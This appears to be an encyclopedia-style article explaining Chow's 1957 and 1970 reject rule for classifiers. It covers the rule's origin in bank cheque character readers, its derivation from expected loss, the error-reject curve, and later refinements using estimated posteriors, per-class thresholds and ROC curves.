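# Chow's reject rule and the optimal error–reject tradeoff

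## The 1957 rule for when a character reader should refuse to decide

Chow's reject rule is a result in statistical decision theory. It specifies when a classifier, a system that assigns each input to one of several classes, should decline to assign any. Rejecting an input, later also called abstaining, means withholding a decision on it, usually passing it to a person or a further test. In its best-known form, the rule accepts an input when the most probable class is probable enough and rejects it otherwise. The engineer C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. In 1970 he showed how the error rate of the best possible rule depends on how often it rejects.

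Chow worked for the Burroughs Corporation, a maker of business machines, at its research centre in Paoli, Pennsylvania. His paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, addressed a problem that came from banking. It appeared in December 1957, and IEEE Press' *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints it in full.

### Errors and rejects on bank cheques

In 1954 the American Bankers Association appointed a technical subcommittee to choose a printed language that cheque-handling machines of every make could read. Its report, *Magnetic Ink Character Recognition*, which Computers and Automation (1956) reprinted, recommended Arabic numerals in magnetic ink, which people could read without a decoder and machines could read through pen strokes and tellers' stamps. The subcommittee measured accuracy by how many items a machine misread and how many it rejected as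 unreadable. It had hoped for no more than one reject in 200 items. It was stricter about errors, because the expense of finding and correcting them could cancel much of what automation saved.

Chow's example was a reader that the Stanford Research Institute had built for the Bank of America. Eldredge, Kamphoefner and Wendt (1956) describe how it worked in *Automatic Input for Business Data-Processing Systems*. The cheque passed a magnet and then a read head, which turned each character into a voltage that varied over time. A delay line with 18 taps held the whole waveform for an instant, so that the circuits behind it received 18 voltages at once. Each character had its own correlation network, which multiplied the tap voltages by fixed weights matched to that character's ideal waveform and added the results. With perfect printing and noiseless electronics, the network for the true character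 would always give the highest output.

Real printing smudges and fades, and the electronics add noise, so the highest output sometimes belongs to the wrong character. The Stanford engineers therefore had the machine reject a character, and set the cheque aside for a clerk, if any other network's output reached a set fraction of the highest, say 90%. Lowering the fraction produced more rejects and fewer errors. In a laboratory run of 100,000 cheques, each carrying a ten-digit number, Kamphoefner reported that the latest model rejected fewer than 1 in 500 and misread about 1 in 20,000.

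Suppose a character reader receives 1,000 characters, rejects 100 and misreads 18 of the other 900. Its reject rate R is 10% and its error rate E is 1.8%, both as shares of all inputs. Its coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, is 90%. Its selective error, the share of accepted inputs it gets wrong, is 18 out of 900, or 2%. A reader can always lower E by rejecting more characters, down to zero if it rejects them all, so an error rate means little without the reject rate.

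The Stanford reject test was sensible engineering, but nobody had derived it from any theory. Chow wanted to find the best possible test.

### The decision with the least expected loss

Chow treats reading as a problem of statistical inference. There are c characters. Each has a prior probability, the chance that it comes up before the machine has measured anything. Each also has a noise distribution, F(v | i), which gives the probability density of observing the voltages v when the true character is i. Together these yield the posterior probability of each character, its probability given the observed voltages:

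P(i | v) = p(i) F(v | i) / [p(1) F(v | 1) + … + p(c) F(v | c)]

Suppose that fours and nines are equally common, that only these two characters could have produced the observed voltages, and that a four produces them 17 times for every 3 times a nine does. The posterior probability of "four" is then 17/20, or 0.85. If nines were three times as common as fours, the posterior for the same voltages would be 17/26, or about 0.65.

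The machine can name any of the c characters or reject, so it has c + 1 possible decisions. Each pair of a true character and a decision has a loss, a number that measures how bad that outcome is, in dollars or any other unit. Chow lets the losses vary because errors differ in their consequences. Reading a four as an asterisk, for example, may do less harm than reading it as a nine. He requires only that, for each true character, a correct reading has a smaller loss than a reject, and a reject has a smaller loss than any misreading.

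The expected loss of a decision is the average of its losses over the characters that might be the true one, each weighted by its posterior. Writing L(i, j) for the loss when the true character is i and the decision is j:

expected loss of j = L(1, j) P(1 | v) + … + L(c, j) P(c | v)

Chow's general rule is to compute the expected loss of each of the c + 1 decisions, given the observed voltages, and make the decision with the smallest. This minimizes the machine's overall expected loss, because that loss is an average over all possible sets of voltages and the machine decides on each set separately. Choosing randomly between decisions cannot help, because a weighted average of their expected losses is never below the smallest one.

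In his algebra Chow measures every decision against rejection. A machine that rejected every character would incur the average cost of a reject and nothing else. Naming a character pays only where it brings the expected loss below that figure, so a machine that follows the rule never does worse than sending all the work to clerks. (This leaves out the price of the machine.)

Chow also sketches the circuit. One bank of components computes the noise densities from the voltages, a later bank applies the priors and losses, and a comparison stage picks the smallest result. To change the losses assigned to errors, an owner would have to adjust only the later bank.

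### From costs to a threshold

The rule becomes much simpler if all correct readings cost the same, all rejects cost the same and all errors cost the same. If the likeliest character has posterior P, naming it has an expected loss of

P × correct cost + (1 − P) × error cost

while rejecting has a certain loss equal to the reject cost. Naming is at least as good when P is at least (error cost − reject cost) / (error cost − correct cost). The 1957 paper writes β for this fraction. In 1970 Chow switched to its complement, the rejection threshold

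t = (reject cost − correct cost) / (error cost − correct cost)

so that β = 1 − t. The machine accepts an input when its largest posterior is at least 1 − t and rejects it otherwise. A larger t means a more permissive machine. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits this cost-based model to the 1970 paper, but the 1957 paper already contains it.

Suppose the loss is 10 for an error, 1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading. Then t = 0.1, and the machine names a character only if its posterior is at least 0.9. If the posteriors are 0.85 for "four" and 0.15 for "nine", naming "four" has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. The machine rejects the character because the loss for rejecting is only 1.

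Now suppose the alternative is an asterisk instead of a nine, and misreading an asterisk as a four has a loss of only 2. The posterior of "four" is still 0.85, but naming it now has an expected loss of 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, so the machine accepts. When different errors have different losses, the decision depends on which characters hold the remaining probability as well as on the largest posterior.

Unequal losses can even make it best to name the less likely character. Suppose the posteriors are 0.6 for "four" and 0.4 for "asterisk", and the loss is 1.5 for reading a four as an asterisk and 10 for reading an asterisk as a four. The expected loss is then 4 for naming "four", 1 for rejecting, and 0.9 for naming "asterisk", so the best decision is "asterisk". The familiar threshold rule is a special case, and it is the wrong formula for problems in which some mistakes are much worse than others.

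Even when all errors cost the same, rejection is useful only if its cost is fairly low. The largest of c posteriors is always at least 1/c, so a machine with t at or above 1 − 1/c never rejects. With two classes and no cost for correct readings, this happens when a reject costs at least half as much as an error.

How much a reject matters depends on the work around the machine. In her 1961 survey of the field, the National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition*, Mary Elizabeth Stevens calculated when a reader would pay for itself in offices that employed keypunch operators to retype documents for computers. An office with 50 operators at $4,000 a year could buy a $300,000 reader, spread the price over five years, and break even with the machine rejecting 70% of documents. Thirty-five operators would stay on to type those. Stevens suggested halving such figures for safety,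 which still leaves 35%, seventy times the rate that the bankers had hoped for. In such an office, a rejected document goes back to the typist who would have handled it anyway, but in a cheque-sorting line a reject interrupts a process that otherwise runs by itself, so two owners of the same reader could reasonably choose very different thresholds.

### Why no rule with the same reject rate makes fewer errors

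Some owners cannot assign a cost to an error but know how many rejects their clerks can handle. For them, Chow poses a second problem: find the rule with the lowest error rate among all rules that reject a given share of inputs. The optimal rule again names the most likely character when its posterior reaches β and rejects otherwise. The designer now adjusts β until the machine rejects the required share, rather than deriving it from costs.

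Chow proves this in an appendix, in two steps. The proof starts with any competing rule that has the same reject rate, even one that names unlikely characters or rejects at random.

The first step is to construct a modified rule that rejects with the same probability as the competitor at every set of voltages, but always names the most likely character when it accepts. The reject rate is unchanged, and at each accepted input the chance of a correct reading is the same or higher. Since every input ends as a correct reading, an error or a reject, the error rate is the same or lower.

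The second step compares this modified rule with Chow's. Both choose the most likely character whenever they accept an input, so they can differ only in which inputs they reject. Because their reject rates are equal, the inputs that only the modified rule accepts must make up the same share of all inputs as those that only Chow's rule accepts.

Suppose that β is 0.9 and that, out of 1,000 characters, each rule accepts 20 that the other rejects. The 20 that only the modified rule accepts all have a largest posterior below 0.9, because Chow's rule rejected them, so the modified rule reads fewer than 18 of them correctly on average. The 20 that only Chow's rule accepts have a largest posterior of 0.9 or more, so Chow's rule reads at least 18 of them correctly on average. The modified rule therefore makes more errors on average. The same argument holds for any β and any amount of disagreement,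 so no rule with the same reject rate has a lower error rate than Chow's.

The argument assumes that some β gives exactly the required reject rate. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, point out that this needs a continuity assumption, which Chow made without stating it. Suppose that in a two-class problem 4% of inputs have a largest posterior of 0.6, another 10% have 0.8, and the rest are higher. Depending on β, the machine rejects none of the inputs, 4% of them, or at least 14%, so no β gives a reject rate of 9%. Shekhar and colleagues prove that randomising at the boundary is optimal for two classes. In this example, the machine would reject every input at 0.6 and reject each input at 0.8 with probability one half. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* uses the same method for a related problem, in which the designer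 fixes a tolerable selective error and maximises coverage. The continuity assumption hardly matters for Chow's own machine, since voltages with smoothly varying noise produce smoothly varying posteriors, but it matters more when the inputs take only a few distinct values.

### Reading without errors, and the test already in use

Chow also asks when a machine could avoid all errors without rejecting everything. The noise must be bounded so that each character can produce some voltages that no other character can. The error-free machine, which has threshold t = 0, names a character only when the observed voltages are possible for that character and impossible for all the others.

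In a one-voltage example, a four is equally likely to produce any value from 0 to 10, and a nine any value from 8 to 18. The machine reads values below 8 as fours and values above 10 as nines, and rejects the rest. It makes no errors and rejects 20% of its inputs. Chow proposes using the share of inputs an error-free machine can accept to measure the quality of a typeface and its printing, since better-shaped numerals and cleaner printing shrink the overlap. Under Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, which engineers usually assume, every character can in principle produce every voltage, so an error-free machine has to reject everything.

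After deriving the optimal rule, Chow returns to the reject test on the correlation networks, which compares the second-highest output with a fraction of the highest. He works out the optimal machine for two noise models and observes that the simple test is not optimal for either.

In one of them, suggested by his colleague I. M. Sheaffer, the probability of an observation is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the observed voltages and the character's ideal voltages, and is zero beyond a right angle. Here the correlation networks are exactly the right circuits, once a rectifier has set their negative outputs to zero. If all characters are equally common, the posterior of each is its output divided by the sum of all the outputs. If two networks output 10 and 8 and the rest output zero, the leading posterior is 10/18, or 0.56. If four networks output 10, 7, 7 and 7 and the rest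 output zero, it is 10/31, or 0.32. A test that rejects when the runner-up exceeds 75% of the leader would reject the first case and accept the second, because it ignores every output below the runner-up. This simple test coincides with Chow's rule when the vocabulary has only two characters, but can differ from it when there are three or more.

Chow's other model adds independent Gaussian noise to each voltage. The optimal circuit then has to measure squared distances between the observed and ideal voltages. If the ideal signals are all equally strong and the noise is the same at every tap, the odds between two equally common characters depend on the difference between their network outputs. The simple test uses the ratio, so it treats outputs of 10 and 8 like outputs of 5 and 4, although the first pair is stronger evidence. If each unit of difference multiplies the odds by 2.7, the more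 likely character has a posterior probability of 0.88 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second.

The Stanford engineers had a reason to prefer ratios. Eldredge and colleagues report that a lightly printed character could give a signal only one fifth as strong as a heavily printed one, and a ratio stays the same when all the outputs shrink by the same factor. Chow's Gaussian example leaves out this variation because it assumes that the ideal voltages are fixed. His verdict on the simple test is correct for the noise he assumed, but it does not show that the test was a poor choice for the ink the Stanford machine had to read.

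Chow assumes that the designer knows the priors, the noise distributions and the losses in advance, so his proofs do not cover a machine that runs on estimated probabilities. He concedes that "a realistic estimate of noise statistics is not easy to obtain". Later measurements of typewriting support him. Stevens cites a finding that successive imprints of one character on the same page differed in reflectivity by as much as 30%. Chow thought the demand for accurate readers justified the expense of gathering such statistics. He also suspected that the optimal machine would often cost too much to build, and offered it partly as an ideal on which engineers could model cheaper circuits.

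## The 1970 paper: how many errors each rejection removes

The 1957 rule makes the fewest errors possible at any given reject rate, but Chow's proof did not show how many errors that is, or how many more the machine would avoid by rejecting a few more characters. Engineers found out by testing. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) describes the usual practice of running the machine on fresh sample patterns and using the shares it misread and rejected as estimates of the error and reject rates. In 1966, for example, IBM researchers reported about 1% errors with 7% rejects from a computer simulation of a reader for 1,000 printed Chinese characters. Repeating such a test at several thresholds gives an error–reject curve, which plots the error rate E against the reject rate R.

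Chow, by then at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, published a theory of the curve in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* in January 1970. His main result is that the reject function R(t), which gives the reject rate at each threshold t, determines the whole curve. He called this relation "somewhat unexpected".

### Limits on errors and rejects

The chance of error on an input is 1 minus its largest posterior probability, so Chow's rule accepts inputs whose chance of error is at most t and rejects the others. Raising t from 0.1 to 0.2 adds inputs with a largest posterior between 0.8 and 0.9 to those already accepted. Raising t therefore never increases the reject rate R or decreases the error rate E.

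Since no accepted input has a chance of error above t, their average chance of error cannot exceed t either. Multiplying by coverage gives Chow's bound:

E(t) ≤ t × [1 − R(t)]

The selective error is therefore never more than t. An owner who can tolerate errors in 2% of accepted characters can safely set t at 0.02. This is usually stricter than necessary, because most accepted inputs have a chance of error well below t.

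A few months later, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a matching limit on rejects. Every rejected input has a chance of error above t, so classifying the rejected inputs would add at least t × R(t) to the error rate. This addition cannot exceed E₀, the error rate of a machine that never rejects, so R(t) is at most E₀/t. For example, a character-reading machine that misreads 1% of characters when it classifies them all will reject at most 10% at t = 0.1. Hellman and Raviv also showed that if the machine measures the same object repeatedly, with independent noise each time, the reject rate at a fixed threshold falls exponentially with the number of measurements.

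### The slope of the curve

Suppose the designer lowers the threshold slightly, from t to t − Δt. The machine now rejects a thin strip of inputs that it used to accept, all with a chance of error between t − Δt and t. If the strip holds a share ΔR of all inputs, rejecting it removes between (t − Δt) × ΔR and t × ΔR errors. As Δt shrinks, these two limits meet, and the slope of the error–reject curve is

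dE/dR = −t

At t = 0.2, the next 100 rejects remove about 20 errors and 80 characters that the machine would have read correctly. Print quality and noise determine how many inputs lie in the strip, but not the proportion of errors in it.

With two classes, the largest posterior is never below one half, so even the first rejects remove at most one error for every two patterns rejected. With ten digits, they could remove up to nine errors for every ten patterns rejected, but only if those patterns were smudges equally likely to be any of the ten digits.

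Raising the reject rate requires lowering the threshold t, so each additional reject removes fewer errors. The error–reject curve is therefore convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening. Chow thought this matched engineers' experience that removing the last few errors takes an excessive number of rejects.

The slope also explains why the 1957 cost formula gives the right threshold. If a correct reading costs nothing and an error costs as much as five rejects, the formula gives t = 0.2. At that point on the curve, five more rejects remove one error, so they cost as much as they save. Beyond it, rejects cost more than they save. An owner who picks a reject rate without considering costs still implicitly sets the cost of an error relative to a reject, and can calculate it from the slope.

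### Two overlapping bell curves

Chow's first example has two equally common classes and a single measured value for each input. The values in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and the two distributions have different means but the same standard deviation. The error–reject curve then depends only on s, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Chow plots it for s = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

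The optimal machine rejects values near the midpoint between the means, where the two classes are hard to tell apart. Measured in standard deviations, the rejected band extends on each side of the midpoint by

d = (1/s) × ln(1/t − 1)

Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the two rates are

E = Φ(−s/2 − d)

R = Φ(−s/2 + d) − Φ(−s/2 − d)

If s = 2 and t = 0.2, then d is half the natural logarithm of 4, or 0.69. The machine makes an error when noise carries a value beyond the far edge of the band, which is 1.69 standard deviations from the mean of its class. This happens to 4.5% of inputs. The machine rejects the 33.4% that land inside the band and reads the remaining 62.1% correctly. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds.

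| Threshold t | Reject rate R | Error rate E | Selective error | Errors removed per 100 extra rejects, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | – |
| 0.3 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 15 |
| 0.01 | 90.2% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5 |

The first rejections remove one error for every two inputs rejected, and by t = 0.1 it takes ten rejections to remove one error. Rejecting a fifth of the inputs halves the error rate. Lowering it to 1 in 2,000 requires rejecting nine inputs out of ten.

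Improving the measurements helps far more than lowering the threshold. Averaging four independent measurements of each input halves the noise, which doubles s to 4. At t = 0.1, the reject rate drops from 52.1% to 6.8% and the error rate from 1.8% to 0.5%.

### Curves measured on real readers

The US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology later compared dozens of systems from companies and universities for reading hand-printed characters (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*). The report uses "error rate" for the selective error, but its fitted curves are easy to convert into E. IBM's digit reader had an error rate of 3.5% when it rejected nothing, 1.4% when it rejected 5% of digits and 0.65% when it rejected 10%. Rejecting the first 5% of digits removed about 2 percentage points of error, and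 rejecting the next 5% removed only 0.8. A formula in which the errors removed by each further reject decline exponentially fitted most systems well for reject rates up to 14%.

A digit reader from OCR Systems, a Pennsylvania company, shows why the whole curve matters. It misread 1.56% of digits when it rejected none, about the same rate as a person who classified the first 10,000. But its confidence scores hardly distinguished correct readings from wrong ones. On its fitted curve, rejecting the 10% of digits with the lowest scores reduced E from 1.55% to 1.35%, while rejecting 10% at random would have reduced it to 1.40%.

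Wilkinson and colleagues also compared the readers with an ideal one, which rejects only characters it would have misread until no errors remain. At the start of their curves, readers easily achieved 30% of the ideal slope but hardly ever 80%. The curves' similar shapes suggested that the readers were close to some limit, yet they were far from the ideal, and Wilkinson and colleagues left this as a paradox. Chow's theory partly explains it, because in general even a machine that knows the true posteriors cannot reach that ideal. If a smudge is equally likely to be a four or a nine, the machine has an even chance of guessing right, so rejecting 100 such smudges removes only about 50 errors.

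### The error rate as an area

At t = 0 an optimal machine makes no errors. Its error rate at any higher threshold is therefore the sum of the errors in all the strips of inputs that it has accepted on the way up from zero. Each strip contributes its share of inputs multiplied by its chance of error, which gives Chow's central formula:

E(t) = −∫ s dR(s), for s from 0 to t

The minus sign is there because R falls as the threshold s rises. This is a Stieltjes integral, which weights each change in R by the threshold at which it happens and works even if R changes in jumps. Integration by parts turns it into

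E(t) = ∫ R(s) ds − t × R(t), again for s from 0 to t

On a graph of the reject rate against the threshold, the new integral is the area under the curve up to t. The product t × R(t) is the area of the rectangle that fits under the curve, and E is the area above the rectangle. Once t is high enough that the machine rejects nothing, the rectangle disappears and the area under the curve equals E₀. In the bell-curve example, that area is 0.159.

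The area up to t, including the rectangle, is also the lowest expected loss a machine can achieve when an error has a loss of 1, a reject has a loss of t and a correct reading has none. At t = 0.2 in the same example, the expected loss is 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.334, or about 0.112, compared with 0.159 for deciding on every input and 0.2 for rejecting every input.

A shorter argument shows why the minimum risk equals the area under R(t). For any fixed rule, the risk E + tR is a straight line in t with slope R. The minimum risk at each t is the lowest of these lines, so it grows at a rate equal to the reject rate of the best rule at that t. Adding up this growth from t = 0 gives the area under R(t).

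The argument also holds when the designer chooses what to measure as well as how to decide. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, apply the relation to quantum physics. No measurement can perfectly distinguish two overlapping quantum states, but some measurements have a third, inconclusive outcome. For one pair of states and a reject cost of 0.3, the best measurement gives an inconclusive result 72.4% of the time and a wrong one 4.3% of the time. The expected cost is 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.724, or 0.26, which equals the area under the reject curve up to 0.3. Combes and Ferrie stress that the relation requires both the best measurement and the best decision rule. A machine with a poor rule also has an error–reject curve, but it may not be possible to calculate its errors from its reject counts.

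### A curve with only two points

In Chow's second example, the reject function jumps. The example has two equally common classes, with values distributed uniformly from 0 to 1 for class 1 and from 0.5 to 2.5 for class 2. Outside the overlap between 0.5 and 1, the value determines the class. The overlap contains half of the inputs from class 1 and a quarter of those from class 2, which together make up 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 of all inputs. Throughout the overlap, class 1 has a posterior probability of 2/3, so choosing class 1 has a 1/3 chance of error.

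A fixed threshold t can give only two combinations of error rate and reject rate. If t is 1/3 or more, the machine accepts every input and misclassifies the class 2 inputs in the overlap, so E = 1/8 and R = 0. If t is lower, it rejects the whole overlap, so E = 0 and R = 3/8.

Chow fills the gap by letting the machine reject at random within the overlap. If it rejects each input there with probability one half, then E = 1/16 and R = 3/16. Other probabilities give the rest of the straight line between the two points. The line's slope is −1/3, which is the negative of the threshold at which the jump occurs.

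The area formula still works here. R(t) is 3/8 up to t = 1/3 and zero afterwards, so the area under it is 1/8, which is the error rate without rejection. An ordinary integral using the derivative of R would give zero, because R is flat on both sides of the jump. The Stieltjes integral includes the jump, which is 3/8 of all inputs at a threshold of 1/3, and so gives 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8.

### Checking a model and counting errors without labels

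Chow proposed two practical uses for these results. One was to check a designer's assumptions about the noise. Designers usually assumed a convenient family of distributions, built the machine around it and adjusted the parameters to fit a limited set of samples. From the same assumptions they could calculate an error–reject curve and compare it with the one observed in tests. If the bell-curve model predicts 4.5% errors at 33.4% rejects and the machine makes 8% at that reject rate, the model needs revising. Agreement is weaker evidence, since very different distributions can produce the same curve. In the bell-curve example, any two means and standard deviation with the same ratio s give the same curve.

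Chow's other, bolder proposal was that a designer could run the machine on unlabelled characters, record the reject rate at many thresholds, and calculate the error rate from those reject rates. This is possible because the reject function determines the error rate. Rejects are easy to count, since the machine itself makes them, while finding the errors in a large test is slow and expensive because someone usually has to compare the machine's readings with the originals.

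Suppose 1,000 unlabelled inputs arrive in the bell-curve example. Lowering the threshold in steps of 0.1 sorts them by their chance of error. On average, 98 have a chance between 0.4 and 0.5, 107 between 0.3 and 0.4, 129 between 0.2 and 0.3, 187 between 0.1 and 0.2, and 479 below 0.1. Using the middle of each range, the expected number of errors without rejection is

98 × 0.45 + 107 × 0.35 + 129 × 0.25 + 187 × 0.15 + 479 × 0.05 ≈ 166

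The exact figure is 159, and smaller steps would bring the estimate closer to it. Nobody has had to check a single reading.

The calculation depends on accurate posteriors. If a machine computes a posterior of 0.95 for characters that it reads correctly 85% of the time, the method estimates 5 errors per 100 of them instead of 15. Adding more unlabelled characters won't correct this.

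## From 1970 to 2005: using the rule with estimated probabilities

Chow's theory assumes that the true posterior probabilities are known. In practice, designers estimate them from labelled samples and apply the rule to the estimates as if they were true, which is called a plug-in rule. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, found that Chow's proposed method for estimating errors without labels is very precise when the posteriors are right but badly misleading when they are estimated from too few samples.

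### Estimating errors without labels

Fukunaga and Kessell averaged the computed chance of error over all the unlabelled inputs. If the posteriors are correct, this average is a better estimate of the error rate than a count of actual errors. An input with a 30% chance of error always adds 0.3 to the total, whereas in a count it adds either 0 or 1. With m classes, the variance per input is lower by at least E/m, where E is the error rate without rejection.

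In Chow's bell-curve example with s = 2, a machine that rejects nothing makes 159 errors per 1,000 inputs on average. An error count over 1,000 labelled inputs is typically off by about 12, while the sum of the computed error probabilities for 1,000 inputs is typically off by about 5. Counting would need about six times as many inputs to be equally precise. Ignoring the labels gives a better estimate because a correct model already gives the error probability of every input, so counting the actual errors only adds noise. Fukunaga and Kessell conceded that this may seem paradoxical.

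They also turned Chow's idea for checking a model into three statistical tests that need no labels. The simplest compares the average chance of error with the value the model predicts. A chi-square test does the same for the number of inputs in each of several ranges of error probability, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does it for the whole distribution. A wrong model can still pass all three. If a designer accidentally swapped the names of the two classes in the bell-curve example, every reject rate would match the prediction, but the machine would misclassify 84% of its inputs.

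Fukunaga and Kessell then studied machines that had to estimate their parameters. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix, they calculated average error–reject curves for inputs with 5, 20 and 100 measurements. The curves depended almost entirely on the number of labelled samples per measurement. To come reasonably close to the optimal curve, a machine needed at least 10 samples of each class for every measurement. By this rule, a reader like the Stanford machine, with its 18 voltages, would need at least 180 samples of each character.

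For two classes with different patterns of spread, Fukunaga and Kessell ran simulations with eight measurements per input and parameters taken from data on the letters A and B. They fitted the model 25 times at each sample size and tested each fit on 2,000 new inputs. The machines needed somewhat more samples than before, and they reported that the error rate computed without labels "drastically underestimates" the true one.

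With estimated posteriors, Chow's rule can understate the chance of error, partly because it uses the largest posterior, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a smudge is equally likely to be a four or a nine, but the estimated posteriors are 0.6 and 0.4, with either digit equally likely to get the 0.6. Each digit's estimate is right on average, but the larger one is always 0.6, so the machine always computes a 40% chance of error when the true chance is 50%.

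In a follow-up paper, Fukunaga and Kessell dropped the Gaussian assumption and estimated each posterior from the classes of the k nearest labelled samples. With many samples, the resulting error estimate is on average a lower bound on the error of the best possible classifier. When k = 1, the estimated chance of error is always zero because the only neighbour belongs to a single class. A modified version gives an upper bound, and both bounds approach the best classifier's error as k grows.

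### Curves that need only a ranking

Inaccurate posteriors can still give the same error–reject curve as the true ones, because only the order in which the machine rejects inputs matters at a given reject rate. A machine that computes 0.99 whenever the true posterior is 0.9, and 0.95 whenever it is 0.7, greatly underestimates its error rate but still rejects the right inputs first.

The Census Bureau's 1992 comparison of handprint readers relied on such rankings. More than 25 organisations submitted a confidence value for each of 58,646 digits, and the organisers used only the order of these values. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, give the formula behind the exponential flattening of the curves. With errors as a share of all inputs, it is

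E(R) = (E₀ − E_min) × exp(−R/r₀) + E_min

As before, E₀ is the error rate without rejection. E_min is the level at which the curve flattens out, and r₀ sets how quickly it flattens.

For IBM's reader, E_min was 0.16% and r₀ was 5.23%. About 64 of every 100 digits at the very start of its reject list were therefore errors, but once it had rejected 10% of its inputs, only about 9 of every 100 digits it rejected next were errors. Of 26 systems, 23 started with between 53% and 74% of the ideal slope. This similarity surprised Geist and Wilkinson because the systems used very different methods and their error rates without rejection differed by a factor of more than five.

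A comparison with a person suggests that the readers were not yet near the limit that Chow's theory sets, despite this uniformity. Geist had classified the first 10,000 digits, marking 1.22% as ambiguous and misreading 0.35% of the rest. At the same reject rate, the best machine's selective error was more than four times Geist's. Most of its remaining errors must therefore have been on digits that a person could read.

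The slope alone can also mislead. One entrant got an unusually steep curve by deliberately giving an illegal answer for most of the digits it was about to reject. This made nearly all its rejects count as errors, but it also raised the entrant's error rate when nothing was rejected.

### One threshold for each class

Estimation errors do more damage when they change the ranking of inputs. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) considered two overlapping classes for which the estimated posterior is too high on one side of the overlap and too low on the other. A single threshold then accepts some inputs it should reject where the estimate is too high, and rejects some it should accept where the estimate is too low. Moving the threshold to correct one mistake makes the other worse.

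For example, suppose a digit reader computes a posterior of 0.9 for each of 100 fours and reads 80 of them correctly, and computes a posterior of 0.8 for each of 100 nines and reads 90 of them correctly. If it has to reject 100 of these characters, a single threshold rejects the nines and leaves 20 errors among the fours. Rejecting the fours instead would leave only 10 errors among the nines.

Fumera and colleagues therefore gave each class its own threshold. The machine still chooses the class with the largest estimated posterior, but accepts the input only if that posterior reaches the threshold for the chosen class. In the example, thresholds of 0.95 for fours and 0.75 for nines produce the better result. The method helps when the estimates are off by different amounts for different classes, but not when the estimates are too high for smudged fours and too low for clean ones, because all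 fours share a threshold.

They proved that for any reject rate, there are per-class thresholds that are at least as accurate on accepted inputs as a single threshold. This is a weak guarantee, since setting all the thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule. Any practical benefit depends on whether a designer can find better values from a limited sample.

Fumera and colleagues ran their experiment on satellite-style optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Each of the 10,944 pixels had 15 measurements and belonged to one of five classes: sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network on 5,124 pixels. A search procedure then raised the per-class thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the change that gained the most accuracy per additional reject. With both classifiers, the per-class thresholds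 gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at reject rates up to 20%.

However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels that they used to measure the accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set that one threshold cannot. If every pixel in two groups of 100 has a 40% chance of error, one group will typically contain five or six more errors than the other by luck alone. Thresholds tuned on the test set would reject the group with more errors, and the resulting gain would disappear on new pixels. The search found better thresholds for the Feltwell test pixels, but the results do not show how much of the gain would carry over to other pixels.

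The later paper *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) chooses each class's threshold on a separate validation set, using a statistical test meant to keep the machine from rejecting inputs it would mostly classify correctly. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that several thresholds take more data and computation than one. It describes calibration as an alternative, in which the designer first corrects the confidence scores so that they mean the same thing everywhere and then needs only one threshold.

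### Two thresholds from an ROC curve

With two classes, a designer can also derive the thresholds directly from measured performance. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) does this with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The classifier gives each input a score, with higher scores favouring the positive class, such as "has diabetes". The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of positives scoring above a cut-off) against the false-positive rate (the share of negatives scoring above it) as the cut-off varies. Both rates rise as the cut-off falls.

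Tortorella's machine has two cut-offs. It answers "negative" below the lower one and "positive" above the upper one, and rejects everything in between. The total expected loss splits into a part that depends only on the lower cut-off and a part that depends only on the upper one, so the designer can optimise them separately. Each optimum lies where the ROC curve has a particular slope:

upper cut-off: slope = [p(N)/p(P)] × (false-positive loss − reject loss) / (reject loss − true-positive loss)

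lower cut-off: slope = [p(N)/p(P)] × (reject loss − true-negative loss) / (false-negative loss − reject loss)

where p(P) and p(N) are the prior probabilities of the two classes. Rejection is worthwhile only if the slope for the upper cut-off is greater than the slope for the lower one.

These formulas are closely related to Chow's rule. Lowering the cut-off past a narrow strip of scores raises the true-positive rate by the fraction of all positives that fall in the strip, and the false-positive rate by the fraction of all negatives that do. The slope of the ROC curve there is the ratio of these fractions, and multiplying it by p(P)/p(N) gives the odds that an input with that score is positive. Suppose the classes are equally common and the loss is 1 for an error, 0.1 for a reject and 0 for a correct answer. The two slopes are then 9 and 1/9, which correspond to posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1,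 the same thresholds as in Chow's rule with t = 0.1.

Santos-Pereira and Pires (2005) made this connection between Tortorella's rule and a generalised version of Chow's in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*. With an exact ROC curve, the two rules reject the same inputs if the score is the true posterior. Tortorella's rule still rejects those inputs if the score is a distorted posterior that ranks the inputs correctly, because the ROC curve depends only on the ranking. The plug-in rule uses the distorted values as if they were true posteriors, so its thresholds are in the wrong places.

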